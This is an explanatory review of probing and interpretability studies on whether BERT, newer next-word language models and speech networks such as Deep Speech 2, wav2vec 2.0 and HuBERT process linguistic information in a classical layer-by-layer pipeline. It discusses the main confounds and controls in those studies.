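The surface tasks do peak early. Jawahar and colleagues also tested a BERT with random weights, and at layer 12 it beat the trained one by 21.4 points on sentence length, so training evidently makes the upper layers worse at holding surface information. But the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and four of the five semantic tasks peak at layers 6, 7, 9 and 9. Only the fifth, the replaced-word task, peaks at the top. Many of the differences between layers are also tiny. For example, tense scores stay between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11.

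Niu and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the order of the tasks' best layers matched the sequence surface, syntax, semantics. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.596 for all the tasks and 0.269 without the two surface tasks. When each task had to have its own layer, the two values were 0.455 and 0.049. Niu and colleagues also agreed with a reviewer that tense and the number of the subject or object are arguably matters of grammar, although the test suite labels them as semantic.

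Another experiment by Jawahar and colleagues found some syntax in BERT's lowest layer. They grouped short phrases by their vectors, without using labels, and compared the groups with the true phrase types, such as noun phrase and verb phrase. The match was 0.38 at layer 1 and between 0.16 and 0.20 from layer 6 onwards, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) tested whether the order holds outside English by probing BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and a multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It used the same type of probe as Tenney and colleagues on six Dutch datasets covering part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, entity recognition and coreference. Both networks showed roughly the order seen in English. Tagging and parsing each had one dataset from Wikipedia and one from news articles, and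 the mixing weights followed nearly the same curve on both. The multilingual network's weights always peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's.

De Vries and colleagues then examined one supposed stage, part-of-speech tagging, by training a probe on each of the 13 layers of each network, counting layer 0. They set aside the 85% of test words that all 26 probes tagged correctly. Results for the remaining 1,720 words did not fit a single stage. Scores for closed classes, the small fixed sets such as determiners and pronouns, rose over the first six layers and then mostly stayed level. Probes recognised nouns in early layers and verbs in later ones. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers.

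The tags for some words went from right to wrong and back across the layers. In a phrase meaning "free but responsible", probes on the outer layers of BERTje correctly tagged "maar" ("but") as a conjunction, while those on layers 4, 5 and 10 tagged it as an adverb, which it can also be in Dutch. De Vries and colleagues concluded that BERTje showed pipeline-like behaviour but that each layer had its own specialities, and they advised against taking features from a single best layer.

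### The length of the examples

Jawahar and colleagues also hid the verb of a sentence and trained probes to predict from its vector whether it should be singular or plural. In some sentences, a misleading noun comes between the subject and the verb, as the singular "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". With no such noun, accuracy was 90.9% at layer 1 and never rose above 95.7%. With one, it was 40.4% at layer 1 and climbed to 75.7% at layer 8. With four, when subject and verb were 13.3 words apart on average, it started at 20% and reached only 48.9%, at layer 9. This is a problem for every comparison between tasks, because the same grammatical rule can seem to be handled by the lowest layer or by the middle layers, depending on how far apart the words are.

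Tasks differ in how far apart their words tend to be. An entity is often one or two words long, while the verb and its argument in a semantic role example can be at opposite ends of a sentence. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) asked how much of BERT's apparent pipeline comes from this difference. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its earliest span to the end of its latest, and repeated Tenney and colleagues' measurement on the 12-layer BERT for all the tasks except parts of speech. The original findings held up, but for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

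An invented case shows how this can reverse an order. Suppose BERT resolves parsing examples at layer 2 when they are short and at layer 6 when they are long, and resolves entities at layers 3 and 7. Parsing is then one layer earlier at either length. Suppose also that 90% of the parsing examples in the test set are long and 90% of the entity examples are short:

parsing: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6

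entities: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4

On the averages, entities now seem to come more than two layers before parsing. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal as Simpson's paradox.)

This calculation assumes that every example contributes the same gain in score. The real expected layer gives more weight to examples that gain more, so a group that the word vectors alone already get right has little effect on it. If long examples gained three times as much as short ones, the averages would be 5.9 and 4.0, and the order would still be reversed.

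Slobodkin and colleagues produced this reversal with real examples from the same two tasks. They grouped the test examples by context length (0–2, 3–5, 6–8, and 9 or more). In every group, BERT's expected layer was lower for dependencies than for entities. But when they compared long dependencies (9 or more) with short entities (3–5), dependencies had the higher expected layer. Likewise, constituents came earlier than semantic roles at every length, but long constituents came later than very short roles.

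These mixtures are deliberately extreme. To test realistic ones, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks of a pair the same distribution of lengths and measured the gap in expected layer again. In the invented case, giving entities the lengths of the parsing examples moves their expected layer to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6, and parsing is again one layer earlier. In the real data, matching the lengths shrank one gap by 0.73 layers, or 86%. Another gap grew by 1.24 layers, more than fiftyfold, and for some pairs the order switched.

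By combining every possible mixture of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues obtained 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Seven tasks allow 5,040 rankings, so the data rule out more than 96% of them. Some pairs of tasks keep the same order whatever the mixture, while others, such as semantic proto-roles and relation classification, can go either way. In both of the reversals that the study worked through, the tasks follow the classical order when lengths are equal, with dependencies before entities and constituents before semantic roles. At least for these pairs, unequal lengths could hide a pipeline as easily as they could create the appearance of one.

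Context length is a rough measure of how much context a decision requires. For a single span, it is the length of the span, so "toronto" counts as a very short example, even though nobody could identify it as a team without reading "smoked" or "playoffs". The control therefore misses some of the context that makes entities difficult. It can't be applied to part-of-speech tagging, since every example is one word long.

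### Layers, random seeds and word positions

Niu and colleagues raised a different objection, about the expected layer itself. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlates strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity does not (0.319, which with eight tasks could easily be chance). Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, had already given a reason to distrust the mixing weights. If the vectors at one layer are much smaller than at the others, a probe has to give that layer a large weight to compensate. In XLNet, a relative of BERT, the vectors at layer 0 are tiny, and an earlier study had read the resulting large weight as a sign that XLNet relied on that layer. The vectors in BERT are much more similar in size across layers, so the problem should affect Tenney and colleagues' results less.

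The remaining evidence for the order is the expected layer, but Niu and colleagues think it reflects how widely a task's gains are spread across layers. In Tenney and colleagues' data, every task has its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight have it in layer 1. The tasks differ mainly in how widely the remaining gains are spread. For example, gains spread evenly over a 24-layer network would average out at layer 12.5. If a task gets 70% of its gain from layer 1 and the rest evenly from all layers, its expected layer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12.5, or about 4.5. With 40% from layer 1, it is 7.9. BERT would seem to solve the second task about three layers later, although both tasks have their largest gain in layer 1.

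The data fit this reading fairly well. Niu and colleagues found that the unevenness of a task's gains across the layers correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly (−0.869) as the expected layer does. They concluded that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive, and equally compatible with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. This is a fair criticism of the word "region". It weakens the idea of an order less, because a task that keeps improving up to the top layers needs more of the network than one that stops improving at layer 3.

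They also object to averaging layer numbers, because layers are ranks and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 20 to 21. Some of the gains are also negative. Each probe has access to everything the previous one had, plus one layer, so scores should never fall, but they often do. Tenney and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting, and de Vries and colleagues saw them in Dutch as well.

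Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, and ran it on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks. GridLoc calculates new mixing weights for each sentence, whereas Tenney and colleagues used one set for all sentences. At each layer, a small recurrent network distributes weight over the words, and then a further set of weights combines the layers. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc with 20 random seeds for 30 rounds each and kept the results of every round, which gave 600 rankings per task. The order of the layers again matched the pipeline moderately when surface tasks were included (τ = 0.503) and barely without them (τ = 0.134).

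The layer that received the most weight was unstable. For tense, it varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers in a 12-layer network. On the swapped-words task, this standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. In one run on the replaced-word task, the weights did not settle until about the fifteenth round of training. BERT stayed frozen and the seeds changed only the probe, so the variation between seeds and rounds comes from the measurement. Differences of a layer or less between two tasks in one training run are therefore weak evidence of an order. Even this result depends on treating attention weights as a measure of importance, which Niu and colleagues admit is controversial, and GridLoc's recurrent network could do some of the linguistic processing itself.

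The positions of the important words were much steadier. For almost every sentence, GridLoc put its weight on the same word at all layers, and the choice made linguistic sense. For tense, it weighted the verb, or the piece of the verb that carries an ending such as "-ed". For the subject's number, it weighted the subject noun, and for swapped clauses, the conjunction that joins them.

The exception was the depth of the parse tree, for which the probe gave weight to prepositions at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. The probe had no part-of-speech labels, so the pattern suggests that BERT's vectors distinguish these classes in a way that a classifier trained for another task can use. It also spreads part-of-speech tagging, a single stage of the pipeline, over several layers, as de Vries and colleagues had found by probing for the tags directly. Niu and colleagues could not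 explain how prepositions at layer 3 help to determine the depth of a tree.

### What survives

Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced Tenney and colleagues' order of averages, and something close to it appears in Dutch. The order best describes the contrast between information about individual words, which is available in the lowest layers, and information that requires relating words to one another. The order within the second group is much less certain. Jawahar and colleagues' tasks don't separate syntax from semantics by layer, and neither does GridLoc. The best evidence for a classical order there is that constituents come before semantic roles at every context length. This is one comparison in one network, but it has passed the control most likely to overturn it.

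The claim that each step has its own region now has little support. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested it with a large set of tasks on word forms, such as tense and number, which should belong to the lowest layers. It found nearly uniform mixing weights, with the largest at most 2.24 times the smallest, and in the 50 tasks with the least uniform weights, the higher layers got more weight. Mixing weights are weak evidence, for the reason Fayyaz and colleagues gave, but *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reached a similar view with a different method. It selected the most useful individual neurons for each linguistic task from the whole network, and in BERT they came from every layer. In the other networks it examined, a few layers supplied most of them.

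None of these experiments tested use. The erasures by Elazar and colleagues did, and they gave no single layer for parts of speech.

Where linguistic information is concentrated in a network also depends on what the network has learned to do. Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with XLNet, which learns to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another network has replaced. All three have 12 layers. Instead of using mixing weights, they probed each layer separately and scored it by Voita and Titov's code length. Across five tasks, linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some linguistic information as they turn their vectors back into particular words at the end, whereas ELECTRA's task of spotting replaced words requires context up to the last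 layer.

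## Do today's large language models keep that order?

BERT dates from 2018 and processes whole sentences at once. Most newer language models are much larger and learn by predicting each word from the words before it. Researchers have begun to repeat the BERT experiments on these models, but only where they can read the internal vectors, which rules out the leading commercial systems. The paper that most directly claimed that the order survives later dropped that claim.

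### A claim that disappeared between versions

In August 2025, a preprint by Li and Subramani covered two properties of words, their dictionary form and their inflection. In October they replaced it with a version titled *Echoes of BERT*, which covered eight linguistic tasks and concluded that modern models keep the classical hierarchy, with parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference late. By April 2026, they had gone back to the two properties and to nearly the old title. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the narrower paper in July 2026, and its abstract makes no claim about a hierarchy of tasks.

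So only the narrower claim stands. A dropped result isn't necessarily wrong, but anyone who cites this paper as evidence that modern models rebuild the pipeline is citing a superseded version.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

The 25 models range from BERT and GPT-2 (an early next-word predictor from OpenAI) to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. The test sentences cover six languages. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form well in the first layers, but their accuracy fell steadily in later layers. In DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, it fell from about 90% to 30%. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%, while in Russian it never dropped below about 60%. A small nonlinear probe lost less accuracy, so the upper layers still contained part of the information.

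Inflection behaved differently. Linear probes got 90% to 100% of inflections right at every layer in most languages, and 85% to 92% in Turkish, which packs several grammatical markers into one word. The nonlinear probe did no better.

Next-word prediction could explain why word identity fades. In "Maria sold the Ford", the top-layer vector for "sold" has to favour words such as "the" or "her", and by then the model needs little information about "sold" itself. But this can't be the full explanation, because DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, had the steepest fall.

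A classical tagger works out inflection when it tags "sold" as a past-tense verb. If inflection is equally readable at every layer, it is available early, as the classical order requires, but also late, so it has no position in a sequence. Neither property concerns a relation between words. An experiment that doesn't test parsing, semantic roles or coreference cannot show whether those stages come in the classical order.

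Li and Subramani also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a word's representation to push it from one inflection towards another. In some models the middle layers are so compressed that one or two dimensions hold nearly all the variance. They found steering less effective there, although probe accuracy stayed high, so this is another case where information that is easy to read is hard to control. They scored steering with their own probe and not by the words the model went on to produce, so the results provide no evidence that the models use the inflections.

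### What a model can know from the left context

In the sentence "Maria sold the Ford dealer a house", the natural analysis up to the word "Ford" is that Maria sold a car. The next word, "dealer", shows that this is wrong, because "Ford" only describes the dealer and the thing sold is the house.

BERT can use "dealer" when it computes its vector for "Ford", so its upper layers can correct an early mistake, as they appeared to do with "toronto". In GPT-2 and its successors, each word's vectors at every layer depend only on that word and the words to its left, so the model has to put any correction into the vectors for "dealer" and the words after it.

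A next-word predictor therefore can't tag the whole sentence in its lower layers, parse it in the middle and assign roles at the top, but it could still follow the classical order one word at a time. When "dealer" arrives, the lower layers could identify it as a noun, the next ones attach it to "the Ford", and later ones mark it as the recipient of the sale. That would be more like an incremental parser, which extends a partial tree with each new word, than like the pipelines in which each stage processed a complete sentence.

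This makes the BERT experiments hard to repeat on next-word predictors. If the role of "Ford" depends on later words, a probe cannot reliably read it from the vector for "Ford", and it will do badly at every layer whatever the model's internal order. Probing the last word of the sentence avoids that problem, but that word's vector also holds everything else the model is storing at that point. Differences between BERT and a next-word predictor may then come from which word's vector the researcher probed.

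### The order in which a parse takes shape

*Derivational Probing* (2025) examined one classical stage, parsing, by tracking how a parse tree forms across layers. A network could build the tree bottom-up, completing phrases such as "a major stir" before connecting them to the main verb. It could also start from the main verb and fill in the phrases afterwards, or do both at once.

The method treats a parse tree as a set of distances. In "The concert caused a major stir", "concert" is one link away from "caused", and "The" is two links away. The probe learns a matrix B that makes distances between word vectors match distances in the tree:

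|B m_i − B m_j| ≈ number of links between words i and j

Here m_i is the vector for word i, a mix of its vectors from all layers up to the one being tested. A standard algorithm then joins the words into a tree using the shortest distances, and the score is the share of correct links. The study scored the links between the main verb and its direct dependents (concert–caused, caused–stir) separately from those inside phrases (The–concert, major–stir), and calculated an expected layer for each group.

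The experiment used single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Both sizes of BERT worked bottom-up, and the main-verb links had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types. In GPT-2, also tested in two sizes, the two groups of links had nearly the same expected layer, which suggests that it builds them in parallel.

The BERT result fits the contrast between local and long-range information that survived the earlier controls, but distance, the main confound in the earlier work, may also confound it. Links to the main verb often span more words than links inside a phrase, and the study did not compare the two at equal distances. The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret. The probe measures the distance between "concert" and "caused", but GPT-2 computed its vector for "concert" before "caused" appeared. The study treats BERT as the right model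 for its method and warns that the method cannot follow a word-by-word derivation. GPT-2 may build its trees in parallel, or the probe may be unable to detect the order in which it builds them.

A second experiment tried to connect the timing with behaviour. Each of 1,000 test sentences put a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", and BERT had to rank "avoid" above "avoids". When the smaller BERT failed, the main-verb links tended to form too early. When the larger one failed, they tended to form too late. The study concludes that there is an optimal time to integrate the main clause. But the evidence that timing causes errors is weak, because the smaller model failed on only 16 sentences and the larger on 17, and the two sets of failures point in opposite directions. In both failures that the study illustrates, the two nouns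 are plural ("The consultants behind the architects avoid..."), so linking the verb to the wrong noun would still have given the right answer.

### Grammaticality in the middle layers

Newer models contain information about whether a sentence is well formed. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, none larger than 9 billion parameters. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe on the vector for the last token, usually the closing punctuation, learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

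On sentences that linguists had judged, the probe separated good from bad ones better than the probability the model itself gave each sentence. The English-trained probe also worked on other languages. With the largest Gemma model, it scored 0.83 on Swedish, against 0.66 for the model's own probabilities, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in whether they make sense, the probe did worse than the probabilities. This contrast is good evidence that the probe picked up something closer to syntax than to meaning.

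The probes generally worked best in the middle layers, where the classical order would put syntax. But Wang and colleagues found the signal in most layers, and they did not train a matching probe for meaning, so their results can't show whether syntax comes before meaning. The study tests only whether the signal can be decoded.

"The best layer" is an imprecise term, because each layer of a transformer, the type of network all these models use, has several steps. These include attention, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward network, which processes each word's vector separately. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) took vectors from eight points inside each layer and ran more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models. Choosing both the layer and the point improved accuracy considerably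 more than choosing the layer alone. In the language models, a good fixed choice was the vector just before the feed-forward step, 60% of the way up the network. The probes tested general classification tasks, not the pipeline stages, but Li and Subramani's layer-by-layer curves use only the output of each whole layer, and a curve taken from another point might peak at a different layer.

### Parts of speech in sparse features

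Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the first classical stage, part-of-speech tagging, in Llama 3 8B. They applied a ready-made autoencoder with 131,072 features to layer 30 of the model's 32 layers. They tested it on an English corpus of about 252,000 words and punctuation marks, each labelled with one of 17 part-of-speech tags.

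For each tag they trained a linear classifier that was made to use few features. They ranked the features by how strongly each one favoured the tag, then selected from the top until at least one selected feature was active on each of 95% of the words with that tag. Across all tags this came to 498 features, 12% of which served more than one tag. A classifier using only these 498 got 87% to 89% of the tags right, about the same as one using the whole dictionary (88%). Replacing them all with random features cut accuracy to about 24%.

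No single feature stood for "noun" or "verb". The groups of features were also far from exclusive to their tags, averaging 0.27 on a scale where 1 means that a group is active only on words with its own tag and 0.06 is chance. Small closed classes needed few features, but Bondielli and colleagues caution that this may be because those classes contain few words. A feature for the word "the", for example, covers many of the determiners in a text without representing determiners in general.

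Two baselines further weaken the result as evidence of a tagging stage. The classifier on the sparse features at layer 30 got 88% of tags right, but it got 54% right when each word was given a random tag. Bondielli and colleagues conclude from the 34-point gap that word identity plays a minor role. But a classifier on the model's initial word vectors, which contain no context, also scored 88%. Much of the sparse features' accuracy could therefore come from knowing which tag a word usually has. Vectors taken directly from layer 30 scored 92%, so context adds something, which the sparse features appear to lose.

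The study examined only one layer, so it can't show whether the stages occur in order. It also included no interventions on the model, so it doesn't establish whether Llama uses these features.

### Stages defined by what the layers do

A different approach gives up the linguistic categories and asks what each part of the network contributes to the prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones, without any retraining. This is possible because a transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. With f₁ and f₂ for what two neighbouring layers compute, the normal sequence is

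h₁ = h₀ + f₁(h₀), then h₂ = h₁ + f₂(h₁)

Deleting the first of the two layers gives

h₂ = h₀ + f₂(h₀)

and swapping them gives

h₁′ = h₀ + f₂(h₀), then h₂ = h₁′ + f₁(h₁′)

The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word. Interventions on the first and last layers did the most damage, and the middle layers tolerated them well. From this and further experiments, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

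1. *Detokenization*: the early layers combine neighbouring pieces of text. A model may receive "playoffs" as "play" and "offs", and has to put the word together.
2. *Feature engineering*: the next layers build up information about the words and things in the text.
3. *Prediction ensembling*: in the second half of the network, the vectors come to resemble candidates for the next word.
4. *Residual sharpening*: the last layers suppress what is irrelevant to the final choice.

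This division is also a hypothesis, but it has a different basis from the classical one. Tenney and colleagues defined a stage by the labels a probe could predict, whereas Lad and colleagues defined it by how a layer affects the output. Their last two stages have no counterpart in a text-analysis pipeline, which did not predict the next word. Both schemes can be true, since tagging, parsing and role labelling might all happen, in some order, within the first two functional stages.

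The swapping results are evidence against a strict chain, in which each layer needs the finished output of the layer below. If layer 10 tagged the words and layer 11 parsed the tags, swapping them would leave the parser without input. But a stage spread over several layers could still work after a swap. The overall score could also hold up if the swap damaged only syntax, because many next words are easy to predict without a parse. Most models will predict "States" after "the United" even if their syntactic processing is damaged. Running the same deletions on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are" would better test whether the middle layers parse in sequence.

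### Causal tests of syntax

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence that models use syntactic information. Neuroscientists find the brain areas for a function by looking for the strongest responses to it. The study used the same method on seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to find the units that responded most to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena. The same units responded across different sentences with the same phenomenon, and the models' performance on syntax causally depended on them.

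Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that many of the same units were shared by different kinds of agreement, such as those between subject and verb ("the keys are"), determiner and noun ("these keys"), and a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the senators blamed themselves"). The pattern also held in Russian and Chinese. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models.

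Agreement is not one of the pipeline's categories, however. The classical pipeline handled subjects and determiners in the parser and linked "themselves" to "the senators" in coreference, its last stage. If one set of units contributes to all three kinds of agreement, the models have grouped the work by a grammatical pattern that spans the old stages. The finding is evidence that the models use syntax, but also some evidence that they don't divide it as the classical pipeline did.

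*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German, is a reason for caution about shared units. The German word for "the" changes with the noun's gender and case, so "der Hund" (the dog) becomes "den Hund" when the dog is the object. The study modified language models through training so that they replaced one form of the article with another for a particular gender and case. The changes frequently affected articles in unrelated genders and cases, and the most affected neurons overlapped substantially. The study concludes that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations and not on a strict rule.

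Both studies found overlapping units but interpreted them in nearly opposite ways. Overlap between kinds of agreement could mean that a model has one general mechanism for making words match, or that its knowledge of many word combinations is entangled. To tell which, a researcher would have to disturb the shared units and check what else breaks. If the units form a general mechanism, disturbing them should impair agreement as much for rare and invented nouns as for common ones, without affecting how the model handles the rest of the sentence.

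Neither study tests the order of the stages. Testing it would require erasing part-of-speech information from an early layer of a next-word predictor and checking whether the parse and the semantic roles still form in the layers above. Elazar and colleagues came close with their erasures on BERT, but they measured the effect on its word predictions, not on the later stages.

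## Do speech networks learn phone-like units?

A network trained only to turn audio into letters does the whole job of a classical speech recogniser, but it could do so without a phone stage.

### A recogniser trained on letters

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for phones in Deep Speech 2, Baidu's successor to the recogniser of Hannun and colleagues. The network takes a spectrogram with one slice every ten milliseconds. Two convolutional layers slide small filters over the spectrogram, and each halves the number of slices. Seven recurrent layers then pass information along the recording in both directions. As in the earlier recogniser, the output layer gives each remaining slice a probability for each letter and a few other symbols. After training on about 1,000 hours of people reading English aloud,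 the network got 12% of words wrong in a standard test.

Belinkov and Glass tested a speech network trained without phone labels. They froze the network and ran it on TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which people had marked where each phone begins and ends. At each layer, they trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict which of 60 phones each slice of audio belonged to. Always guessing "s", the most common phone, would give 7.25% accuracy.

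The probes beat that baseline at every layer, but accuracy did not rise steadily with depth and was highest in the lowest layers. Probes on the spectrogram did fairly well, and those on the first convolution did better, but accuracy dropped sharply at the second. It then rose through the recurrent layers to 33.67% at the fifth and fell again over the last two.

This is a weak form of decodability. A classical acoustic model is useful because it makes phones more explicit than they are in the sound, whereas this network mostly made them less explicit. Part of the drop in the probe's accuracy comes from the test itself. After the network halves the number of slices twice, each slice covers four of the original ones and may straddle the boundary between two phones, and the probe has about a quarter as many examples to learn from. When Belinkov and Glass ran the convolutions without skipping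 any slices, the drop was milder, but the curve kept its shape.

They also tested a smaller version of the network with five recurrent layers of a different type. Its best layer reached 37.77% accuracy on phones, better than any recurrent layer of the larger network, yet the smaller network transcribed speech less accurately, getting 15% of words wrong. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but better transcription didn't require more readable phones in the upper layers.

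### Why phones fade near the output

One explanation is that the network has to output letters. Belinkov's thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (2018), gives the example of "c", which English speakers pronounce as *s* in "city" and *k* in "cat". A middle layer may benefit from keeping the two sounds apart, but the top layer has to produce the same letter for both, so it can discard the difference.

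Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this on the smaller network, in English and Arabic, by training some probes to predict phones and others to predict letters. If the top layer merely swapped phones for letters, the letter probes should not lose accuracy there. They did lose some:

| Recordings | Relative drop at the top layer, phones | Relative drop, letters |
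|---|---|---|
| English, LibriSpeech | 5.49% | 4.35% |
| English, TedLIUM | 6.36% | 5.05% |
| Arabic, MGB-2 | 12.94% | 10.60% |

About four-fifths of the drop remains when the probe predicts letters, so the spelling explanation covers only a small part of it.

Another possible reason for the drop in accuracy at the top layers is that they hold information about a longer stretch of sound. Giving the probe seven extra slices on either side raised its accuracy on LibriSpeech by about 20 points at the first two recurrent layers but by only 14 to 15 at the later ones, which suggests that the later layers had already absorbed some of that context. But when Belinkov and colleagues trained probes to predict the phone one to three places earlier or later, most of the top-layer drop remained, and the results for later phones were inconsistent.

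Timing probably also contributes to the drop in probe accuracy near the output. The training transcripts carry no timing, so training doesn't push the network to store a phone exactly where it occurs. In the 2017 experiments, the drop was somewhat milder when the probe was also given neighbouring slices, as one would expect if some of the information had moved into them.

### Phonetic features

Engineers also described phones by how the mouth makes them. Manner of articulation is how the speaker obstructs the air, as in stops such as *t* and nasals such as *n*. Place of articulation is where the speaker obstructs it, such as at the lips or the teeth. In *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015) recorded the responses of individual units in a network. They found units that responded selectively to particular manners and places from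 the first hidden layer onwards, and this selectivity was more explicit in deeper layers. Units selective for the same manner or place responded to different examples of it, so together they covered much of the variation in how people produce a sound.

Nagamine and colleagues studied a network trained on labels for phonemes, the abstract units that distinguish words in a language however a speaker pronounces them. *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* compared networks trained with and without labels, and only those trained with labels developed phoneme representations that stayed stable across pronunciations. This evidence suggests that phone representations in early speech networks came from the classical pipeline's annotations.

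### Networks trained on unlabelled audio

Newer networks learn from audio alone by predicting hidden stretches of the recording. wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the true hidden segment out of a set of distractors, while HuBERT learns to predict which of a fixed set of clusters the hidden sound belongs to. Both use convolutional layers to turn the raw sound wave into slices, then 12 or 24 transformer layers to relate the slices to one another.

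Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, avoided trained probes when they examined wav2vec 2.0. For properties that come as lists of numbers, such as spectrogram values, they used canonical correlation analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of a layer's numbers X and the weighted sum of the reference numbers Y that rise and fall together most closely:

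v₁, w₁ = the v and w that maximise corr(vᵀX, wᵀY)

It then finds further pairs that don't correlate with the earlier ones and averages all the correlations, giving a score of at most 1. For phone and word labels, Pasad and colleagues clustered the vectors and measured how much a vector's cluster reveals about its label.

The lowest layers largely recreated the classical feature extractor. In the 24-layer networks, the similarity to an ordinary spectrogram exceeded 0.75 from the fourth convolutional layer to the second transformer layer, although the network had received only the raw wave. Pasad and colleagues described the layers above as a hierarchy of phones, then word identity, then word meaning, which they measured by comparison with word vectors learned from text. The layers where each kind of information was strongest were:

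| Information | 12-layer network | 24-layer network, 60,000 hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | 6–7 | 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | about the same as phones | 12–18 |
| Word meaning | 7–8 | 14–16 |

In the smaller network, phones come before words, as in the classical pipeline, but only by about one layer. The order is clearer in the larger network, where phone information dips around layers 13 to 17, as word information reaches its highest level, and then recovers. A 24-layer network trained on 960 hours showed no such dip, so the pattern depends on the amount of training audio. The comparison also has the weakness that Slobodkin and colleagues identified in BERT. Because words last longer than phones, a network that widens its context layer by layer would show this order whether or not it builds words out of phones.

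The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 come to resemble the input again, because the network is trained to identify the original masked features. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, extended the comparison to eleven networks and found that the training target largely determines which layers correspond most closely to phones and words. In networks that recover low-level features, as wav2vec 2.0 does, these are the middle layers. In HuBERT and its relatives, which predict clusters taken from one of their own intermediate layers, they are closer to the top. An earlier version of HuBERT, trained on clusters of plain acoustic features, matched phones best at a lower layer.

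Representations barely changed from layer to layer in a network with random weights, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these curves. This is a better control than most of the BERT studies had. If changing the training target can move the phone layer by several places, speech networks have no general "phone layer".

### What training for transcription changes

Pasad, Chou and Livescu also examined versions of wav2vec 2.0 that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on transcribed speech to output letters. The upper layers changed most and stopped reconstructing the input. In the 24-layer network, information about word identity improved in every layer from 19 to 24, but phone information did not always improve.

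They then replaced the top layers with randomly initialized ones before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, replacing the top three of twelve layers cut the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours, replacing one layer cut it only from 11.3% to 10.9%. The original top layers were evidently more useful for the guessing task than for recognition.

In both Deep Speech 2 and wav2vec 2.0, training to produce letters did little to strengthen the encoding of phones near the output, and in wav2vec 2.0 it strengthened the encoding of words.

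### Words that are more than their sounds

A layer that represents phones accurately also identifies most words, since few words share a pronunciation. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tried to separate the two in the 12-layer versions of both networks. They first trained a linear probe to name the phoneme in each slice, and got these accuracies:

| Network | Last convolutional layer | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
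|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 46% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 51% | 72% | 81% | 84% | 84% | 74% |

Always guessing the most common phoneme would be correct for 11.6% of slices. In networks trained on unlabelled audio, phonemes become much easier to decode through successive layers, unlike in Deep Speech 2. The networks' architecture, labels and recordings all differ from those of the 2017 study, so the comparison can't show that training on unlabelled audio causes the difference. HuBERT's training in particular comes close to requiring phones, because it sorts sounds into clusters as a phone inventory does, though nobody specified which clusters to use.

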